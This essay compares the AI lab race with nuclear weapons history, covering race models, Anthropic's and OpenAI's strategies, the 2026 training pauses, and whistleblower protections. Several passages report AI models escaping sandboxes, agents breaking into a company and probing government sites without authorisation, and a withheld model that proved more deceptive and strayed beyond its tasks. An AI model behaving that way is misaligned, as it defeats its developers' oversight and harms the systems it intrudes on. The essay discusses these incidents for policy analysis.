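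Sakharov later agreed with Teller about what would have happened if America had held back. In his *Memoirs* (1990), he wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, would have taken any American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and pressed on. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, disagreed with Teller. In *The Advisors* (1976), he argued that America could safely have waited, because it had a large stock of atomic bombs and could have caught up quickly after a Soviet test. Sakharov and York could both be right, since restraint might have failed to stop Stalin and still have put America at little risk.

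### Sakharov and parity

Sakharov believed that peace depended on neither side having a weapon the other lacked. He wanted this parity, not a Soviet victory, and he worked hard on the weapons. He helped design the bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 and a much more powerful one it tested on 22 November 1955. The blast from the second killed a young soldier in a trench and a two-year-old girl in a shelter.

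At the banquet that evening, Sakharov proposed a toast, hoping that their devices would always explode as successfully over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who was in charge of the test, answered with a crude joke about an old man who prays for strength and guidance. His wife tells him to pray only for strength, because she can do the guiding. Sakharov understood him to mean that scientists made the weapons and other people would decide where to aim them.

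Sakharov began to object to nuclear tests because of fallout. In 1958 he published an estimate that each megaton exploded in the air would eventually kill about 10,000 people, spread over thousands of years. (He assumed that even tiny doses of radiation cause some deaths, which scientists still dispute.) In 1961 he passed Nikita Khrushchev a note against resuming tests, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the guests at a lunch. Sakharov went back to work on a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded, which by his own estimate would eventually kill hundreds of thousands of people.

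In September 1962, Andrei Sakharov tried to stop a test that nearly duplicated another one. He appealed to the minister and then, by telephone, to Khrushchev. The test went ahead, and he put his head on his desk and wept. This was moral distress in Jameton's sense. He went on to support the test ban of 1963, and his weapons career ended after he published abroad, in 1968, an essay on peace and intellectual freedom.

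A country that seeks parity can reach it, but there is no obvious point at which a country is far enough ahead. Once the Soviet Union and the United States both had the weapon, Sakharov had less reason to accept deaths from more tests. Even so, he took years to stop, and he was moved more by the people he was sure the tests were killing than by the chance of a war.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this kind of race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to aim for, from 0 to 1. Safety takes time, so a team's progress is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the most progress wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

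A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if its enmity is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and one leads by *d*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is also roughly its expected payoff from trying. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore hold back as long as *s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the follower from trying to overtake, so *s* = *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

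| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

These figures only illustrate how the model behaves. The leader in the second row cuts corners because the *follower* dreads losing and might take a desperate gamble, which the leader has to allow for. A lab therefore makes itself less safe if it persuades its rival that losing to it would be a catastrophe.

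Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams or more enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's abilities. A team has less reason to cut its safety precautions to the minimum when it doesn't know how close its rival is.

### Should a careful lab join the race?

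In the model, the teams already exist, but someone worried about AI first has to decide whether to start one. Suppose a reckless company working alone would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a more careful lab would carry 10 per cent if it could take its time. If the careful lab joins, the two will hurry each other, and haste will add 5 percentage points to each one's risk, making it 15 per cent for the careful lab and 25 per cent for its rival.

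If each lab is equally likely to win, the total risk is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 25 = 20 per cent, the same as before the careful lab joined. If the careful lab has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the total is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 25 = 19 per cent. A founder with those odds would have taken on a dangerous and demanding project to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

The result depends heavily on how much joining speeds up the race.

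| Haste adds to each lab's risk | Careful lab wins half the time | Careful lab wins 60% | Careful lab always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16% | 15% | 11% |
| 5 points | 20% | 19% | 15% |
| 8 points | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| 10 points | 25% | 24% | 20% |

With 1 point of haste, joining is clearly a good idea. With 8 points, it makes things worse unless the careful lab wins more than 80 per cent of the time, and with 10 it can't help at all. A founder can know roughly how careful she means to be and can guess her chance of winning, but she has little way of knowing how fast her rivals would have gone without her. She may also be wrong about being the careful one, and if her lab is as risky as the other, joining only adds haste.

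### Labs founded out of concern about AI

Several of today's frontier labs began with this argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. Google's main AI lab was DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had publicly worried about extinction for years. In 2021 people who had come to distrust OpenAI founded Anthropic. At least some of these founders must have been wrong, since each group thought its own new lab was the careful one.

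Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a more complicated reason for staying at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he says that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success so that competitors copy them.

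Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated November, gives an example of how it works. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

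In the example above, this would lower the rival's risk. If Anthropic's influence cut it from 25 to 21 per cent, the total risk at even odds would fall from 20 to 18 per cent, and joining would become worthwhile. Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but he offers no estimate of either effect, and it is hard to see how anyone could make a good one.

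In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its competitors into both. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the bargain is a poor one. He also points to Amodei's admission in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, a company in second place could still have much of the good influence.

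Amodei still has one straightforward race in mind. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is close to what Frisch and Peierls thought about Germany. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, though he doesn't say what would convince it.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned around late August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. On 26 November he published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), and updated it on 1 December.

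Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's leaders and staff are sincere, and that their sincerity is part of the problem. If you believe your company is the most likely to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and every compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easier to justify. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable.

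He says Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and helping China through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. He thinks the haste is well over 5 points in the example's terms.

The letter's most original argument is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of others, because it justifies pushing ahead by saying that it can't trust them to lead. Zarkesh felt this incentive himself. The more Anthropic's competitors came to share its concerns, the harder it was for him to dismiss the thought that his own work had done harm. He writes that he saw the full extent of his "motivated reasoning" only after he left.

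This is a form of rationalization in which the comforting belief is a frightening one. Someone who is anxious about AI can feel better about building it by thinking worse of the competition. Similarly, few people working on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos had much reason to look for evidence that Germany was far from building one, and the mission that did look found it. But Zarkesh is describing an incentive to distrust OpenAI, and the distrust may still be justified, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company that summer.

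He credits Anthropic for its research, openness and recent sacrifices, which makes him more believable. But he gives no way to measure how fast the race would have gone without Anthropic. He also formed much of his conviction in hundreds of conversations after he left, many of them with employees of Anthropic's rivals, who have their own biases.

### The training pauses of 2026

Fear slowed work at the leading labs in 2026, at least for short periods. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where it was running.

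In September Altman told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Later that month, after disclosing that its agents had gone into government websites without authorisation, the company paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It then held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent than earlier models but, according to the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

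Anthropic followed on 30 November. It put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its own security and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) describes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

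Fear sped up the physicists but slowed these companies down, probably because the danger came from a different source. Frisch and Peierls feared that somebody else would have a bomb, and the remedy was to have one too. OpenAI's managers had watched their own models escape, and building faster would not fix that. In September Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

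The companies had other motives as well. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by training less. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public less than two weeks before it announced its delay. It could afford to wait, though it risked disappointing its new shareholders. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning. A leader does gain if everyone stops where they are. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a lead also allows a team to be safe, so the leader should slow down first.

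The delays are short. Six weeks is about an eighth of a year, whereas Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

### Proposals for shared limits

A company that slows down alone may lose ground, and OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, already favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules, Fortune reported. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he suggested a way for labs to slow down together.

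Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Labs could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, though he knew they would help competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* implies that this could make the race more dangerous, because rivals now know how far ahead OpenAI is. But the teams in that paper's model can't make agreements, and real labs need to know how far along the others are before they can agree on a limit.

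Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay came out. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, but they also think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) observes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

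*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's own figures to calculate that the log perplexity of the company's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. These figures show that the company was speeding up for months while its staff grew more worried. Much of the faster decline came before the first pause, so it doesn't show that the pauses failed.

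Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's curve in return, offered to work on shared measures, and set out three problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises the problems with his figures.

Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, during reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity), but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Labs could also change their training to worsen a model's perplexity without making it less capable. And a limit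 on pretraining alone would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, roughly estimates the size of the first problem. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the speed of the best ones (between 35 and 75 per cent). If the same were true at the leading labs, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it would be, particularly if a cap left labs with no other way to improve.

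Kaplan also proposed tracking how capable models are when training is finished, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These seem closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure, and Zarkesh had warned that shared tests of this kind might be too difficult to run.

Zarkesh had also predicted that there would be "perfectly reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism", and that Anthropic might struggle to separate them from its competitive interests. Kaplan raised reasonable objections within two weeks. But he also handed over data that labs normally guard, which he would not have needed to do if the company were only looking for an excuse. Whether Anthropic can separate such arguments from its own interests will be easier to judge when a proposed limit would stop one of its models before one of OpenAI's.

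## What happens to dissenters, and what labs can change

Staff are usually the first to know whether their lab is following its own safety rules. Whether they speak up depends partly on the consequences they would face. An employer or a government can make those consequences worse by monitoring, firing or discrediting people who object, but it can also make them less severe.

### The surveillance of Leo Szilard

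General Groves distrusted Szilard from the start. Szilard complained that the Army was slowing the work by dividing it into sealed compartments, and he was still a citizen of Hungary, which was at war with the United States. In October 1942, about a month after taking over the bomb project, Groves drafted a letter for Henry Stimson to sign, asking the attorney general to intern Szilard for the rest of the war. Stimson refused.

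Groves had Szilard followed instead. Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) quotes agents who trailed him in June 1943, three months after he had become an American citizen. They noted that he shopped in delicatessens and would go out of a door, turn round and come back. They found no sign of spying. Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results". He reasoned that a spy would need only one letter or telephone call every three months, which meant that nothing Szilard did could clear him.

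Szilard kept dissenting despite the surveillance. Agents followed him to his meeting with James Byrnes in May 1945, and he began his petition within weeks. But officials who saw him as a security risk could easily dismiss what he said. After Hiroshima he tried to publish the petition, and Groves had it reclassified as secret. Gest quotes Szilard's account of the letter explaining the decision, in which an officer assumed that Groves did not want readers to conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government kept the petition secret until 1958.

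His colleagues took risks too. Gene Dannen, who published the text of Szilard's petition online, describes two undated lists of its signers in the same archive file. The lists sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Dannen concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is possible, but the project was shrinking in 1945 and 1946, and thousands of people who hadn't signed also left. The lists do show that somebody was keeping track of the signers more than a year after the war.

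### The Oppenheimer hearing

Other advisers had more reason to take Oppenheimer's case as a warning than Szilard's, because officials had relied on Oppenheimer for years and had never trusted Szilard.

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to keep secrets from Oppenheimer while they investigated. Kenneth Nichols, who in 1945 had wanted to confine scientists to "proper channels", was now general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission and signed the charges. Most of them concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and what he had told security officers about them, but one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

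A board of three heard the case in April and May 1954. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephones and listened to his conversations with his lawyers. The lawyers had no security clearance and had to leave the room during secret testimony. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him. On 29 June the commission agreed by four votes to one. Its main opinion cited his associations and "fundamental defects" in his character, and did not rely on the hydrogen bomb charge.

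His clearance would have expired the next day. The commission could have ended his access to secrets by waiting, so its decision mattered mainly as a signal to the public and other scientists.

Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin argue in *American Prometheus* that J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing taught scientists to serve the government only as experts on narrow technical questions. The hearing board's reasoning supports their argument, because an adviser who read it would have learned that officials could treat advice they had asked for in 1949 as a security problem five years later.

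There is also evidence that the Oppenheimer hearing did not deter scientists in general from dissenting. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos, whose own jobs required clearances, signed protests. Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi both testified for Oppenheimer, and both were advising Eisenhower a few years later. Bethe led a study in 1958 that helped lead to a pause in nuclear testing. In 1959 the Senate narrowly refused to confirm Lewis Strauss, who had chaired the Atomic Energy Commission during the hearing, as secretary of commerce. David Hill, a physicist who had signed Szilard's petition, testified against him.

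Oppenheimer had also lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviet Union, so an adviser with a clean record could reasonably think he was safe. The historian Jessica Wang shows in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) that loyalty investigations had pushed scientists away from public campaigning well before the 1954 hearing, so the hearing can't explain all of their later caution.

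Bethe and Rabi were too eminent to ignore, and they gave much of their later advice in private. Any deterrent effect would have been strongest among junior scientists who had once joined a left-wing group, but nobody has counted how many of them decided not to write a memo. The hearing probably made open opposition riskier without stopping the best-known scientists from opposing the government in private.

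### OpenAI's exit terms and the Right to Warn letter

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After *Vox* reported on the terms that May, OpenAI withdrew them, and Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But employees deciding whether to sign could not have known whether it would take back theirs.

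In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They made four requests:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of their risks.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies should support a culture of open criticism.
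- Companies should not retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

The signers pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were legal.

Withdrawing the exit terms addressed only one deterrent to dissent. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either. A colleague with concerns might keep quiet in case her objections did lead to her dismissal.

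### Three laws and the danger that is still legal

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, with the EU's whistleblower directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies from August 2026 under the Act's timetable | A bill |
| People protected | Employees, but not contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | Employees; a 2026 version adds contractors |
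| Lawful but dangerous conduct | Only if the danger is catastrophic, and only for staff with certain safety duties | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of a rule | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Going to the press | Not protected | Protected as a last resort, or in an emergency | Not protected |

SB 53 goes further than most American law because it lets an employee report some dangers without showing that anyone has broken a rule, but it defines those dangers narrowly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,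 or escaping its developer's or user's control.

In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI points out that a danger of 49 deaths would not meet the law's threshold, nor would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a person directed the model to carry out would not count either, however large. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. SB 53 would probably not have protected a warning about exactly what happened, because nobody died and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The employee would have needed to show that something much worse was likely, or that OpenAI had broken its own published safety framework.

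SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law only if they are a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute thinks this could mean anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have qualified. The law would not have covered his public posts in any case, because it protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company.

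SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Szilard could not have used such a law in 1945, because the exclusion would have covered dropping the bomb. Today it would matter most to staff worried about a classified military contract.

The law protects employees more strongly once they have been punished for making a protected report. A dismissed employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This burden of proof would help the employee in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safety executive, though her objection may not have concerned a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

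The EU's directive covers more people. A worker may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of EU rules or conduct that defeats their purpose. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their largest models, so ignoring such a risk could be a breach. The Act does not cover systems built only for military use. A researcher in San Francisco would also have trouble using a European law against an American employer.

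The American bill would do the most for people whose fears concern something legal. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The measure was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They think it should go further. But they prefer its test of a "substantial and specific" danger to California's threshold, because federal law has long used that test for government employees and courts have not required a catastrophe.

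Congress could also weaken existing whistleblower protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws. If the final bill overrode SB 53's whistleblower section, staff in California would depend on whatever protection the federal law provided.

### A reporting channel outside the management line

Without waiting for Congress, a lab can let staff take a concern past the manager who made the decision. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel for covered employees. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Directors can overrule managers, but officers are the senior managers, so a complaint about a launch may go back to the people who want the launch.

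The best-known channel run by outsiders is in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for reporting safety problems in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the following year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its analysts read each report, call the pilot if they need to, remove the names and send out warnings. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the scheme does not protect crimes. The scheme now receives roughly 100,000 reports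 a year, and NASA says it has never revealed who sent one.

The scheme has clearly persuaded people to report. The number of crashes it has prevented is much harder to show, because airlines were adding ground-warning systems and improving training over the same years. The number of reports does not measure danger either, since it rises when people trust the scheme more.

Aviation's system of reporting problems without names would be harder for an AI lab to copy than it looks. Almost everyone in aviation wants a confusing chart corrected, but a lab researcher may be reporting a decision her managers made. And if only six people saw a test result, removing her name from a report about it won't hide her identity.

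The most likely failure is a channel that collects concerns but leads to no change, like the one Szilard used for his petition. Gest describes a short story in which Szilard later joked about this. A Russian court tries him for war crimes, and when he cites the petition in his defence, the prosecutor replies that he should have known better than to send it through General Groves. A lab could reduce this risk by letting the outside recipient of concerns delay a release until the board has answered in writing.

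### A right to refuse particular work

A researcher who is allowed to decline a project can stop taking part in it without losing her job or her influence over other work. This removes one form of the obstacle Jameton described.

There is some evidence that refusals can affect a company's plans. In 2018, Bloomberg reported, nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it. The engineers were respected, hard to replace and acting together. Refusal on a large scale changes what an institution can do, as it has in medicine. Italian law lets doctors refuse to perform abortions, and about three in five gynaecologists do, so women in some regions have to travel for a legal procedure.

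When one researcher declines a risky project, her manager usually just finds somebody else. If worried people always decline the riskiest projects, colleagues who aren't worried will staff them. The effect is the same as when ten worried people resign, except that it happens inside one company and outsiders can't see it. Refusing may also hurt a career in ways that are hard to prove, such as a missed promotion.

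The right to decline a project would be more useful if the lab counted refusals and reported the totals to its board. Directors could then learn, for example, that 14 of 20 people had declined a project, something managers might not have volunteered.

### Written conditions for stopping

If a lab decides in June what test result would block a launch, its managers will find it harder to argue in October that the result doesn't matter. They can still override the rule, but they have to do it knowingly.

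OpenAI applied a release standard when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

Holding back a finished model was a real sacrifice, since OpenAI had already paid to train it and was competing closely with Anthropic. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. The decision came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when another incident would have been especially damaging, so it doesn't show that the company would do the same in a calmer year. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news, so OpenAI lost one model and some time but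 kept its competitive position.

A release standard also lets the company keep the model. Staff may still use it for research, and models had escaped OpenAI's control during testing, before any release. A condition for stopping training would prevent more but require a greater sacrifice, and Anthropic dropped its own promise of that kind in February.

SB 53 strengthens written conditions by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework says the company will not release a model that has evaded its monitors in testing, releasing such a model would break California law, and any employee could report it without having to prove a danger to 50 people. A lab can therefore use its framework to let staff safely report dangerous conduct that would otherwise be legal.

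A cautious company has good reason to write precise conditions into its framework, though an anxious legal department has reason to keep them vague. A developer is also allowed to weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Requiring a vote of independent directors, and a delay of several months before a weaker rule takes effect, would make it harder to change a condition just as it starts to constrain the company.

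### Scheduled reviews of the reason for a project

The Manhattan Project continued after its scientists' original reason for building the bomb had gone. Labs could schedule reviews to check whether the reason for a project still holds, and require someone to defend any decision to continue.

No trial has tested this in a weapons programme or an AI lab. The nearest good evidence comes from medicine, where independent boards examine the results of a clinical trial at set times, under rules written before it starts. In the 1980s many American doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent sudden deaths. One part of a large trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, and the trial's monitoring board stopped that part in April 1989. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against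 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

The board could see deaths in both groups, and its members did not earn their living from the drugs. A lab that reviews its reason for racing has no placebo group and usually has only estimates of what its rivals are doing. If its executives conduct the review, they are also judging their own strategy.

Such a review would probably not have stopped the atomic bomb. In December 1944 Groves could have answered that the new purpose was to defeat Japan, and most officials would have agreed. But he would have had to tell the scientists that the purpose had changed. Rotblat might then have been able to explain why he was leaving, and others could have decided whether they accepted the new reason. If an AI company justifies its speed by saying that a less careful rival will otherwise win, reviewers should ask outsiders what that rival is doing, and the company should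 publish at least the conclusion.

### Private technical talks between labs

Staff at competing labs often have to guess how careful the others are. Shaya Zarkesh thought that Anthropic had an incentive to underestimate its rivals' caution, because distrusting them justified its own speed. Regular private meetings between safety researchers could correct such mistakes. Researchers could also use the meetings to share methods for containing a model or to test ways to check that a company has paused.

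Pugwash is the obvious precedent for talks between labs. Participants would need the same freedom to speak for themselves, including to say that a rival's method was better than their employer's.

American competition law is one obstacle to companies slowing down together, because such an agreement could look like a cartel even if its purpose is safety. In 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a defence bill amendment on collaboration over AI security risks. Its text in the Congressional Record begins by defining the antitrust laws, which suggests that they meant to deal with this problem. Even with legal protection, talks between researchers would work better for sharing a monitoring technique than for agreeing to delay a profitable model, because the researchers have no authority to agree to a delay.

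The talks could also make a race worse. In the game-theory analysis in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams sometimes take more risks when they know one another's progress. Researchers could discuss only safety methods and incidents at first, and leave progress towards the next model for talks that aim to agree on a limit.

### Pay that does not punish leaving

AI companies pay many staff partly in shares that they earn over several years. Suppose a researcher is due shares worth $4 million in equal monthly parts over four years, but receives none until she has worked there for a year. After 11 months, waiting one more month to resign would get her $1 million instead of nothing. Without the one-year rule, she could leave at 11 months with about $917,000. The rule encourages her to keep quiet for that month, when the company might release the model she is worried about.

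Research on American health insurance gives some idea of how strongly such penalties keep people in their jobs. The economist Brigitte Madrian estimated in 1994 that fear of losing an employer's insurance reduced voluntary departures by about a quarter. Later studies have found both smaller and larger effects. Most of the workers studied could less easily afford to lose money than AI researchers can, and most had no moral reason to leave.

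A lab could let shares vest monthly from the start, let departing employees sell on the same terms as those who stay, and never make either right conditional on staying silent. It could also pay more in cash, so that a researcher's savings depend less on the company's success.

Making it easier to leave has a drawback, because the people who leave may be the worried ones. But an employee who can afford to leave can also argue with less fear of losing her job, and her manager has more reason to listen if her threat to resign is believable. Labs that make pay fairer therefore also need to give employees a good way to object.

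### Counselling, ethics meetings and moral distress

Hospitals have tried for years to reduce moral distress, and they have tested some of their methods. *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals* (Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies. Thirteen examined education, and nine examined ethics discussions or consultation services. Few of the rest resembled ordinary counselling, though two involved debriefing after hard cases and two mindfulness or resilience.

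In 21 of the studies, researchers directly measured whether distress had changed. Eight studies reported a significant reduction, eight found no significant change, four had mixed results and one found an increase.

| Type of study | Studies | Reported a reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 4 | 2 |
| Comparison group, but not randomised | 5 | 1 |
| No comparison group | 12 | 5 |

Most of the encouraging results come from studies with no comparison group, so they can easily mislead. Staff on a ward may ask for help when their distress is at its worst, and it might then fall even without help. Tavakol, Molazem and colleagues (2023), in *An educational program of reducing moral distress (PRMD) in nurses*, ran a three-month course for 40 Iranian nurses in late 2021, during the pandemic, and found a significant change in their distress scores afterwards. Without a comparison group, nobody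 can separate the course's effect from that of other changes on the wards.

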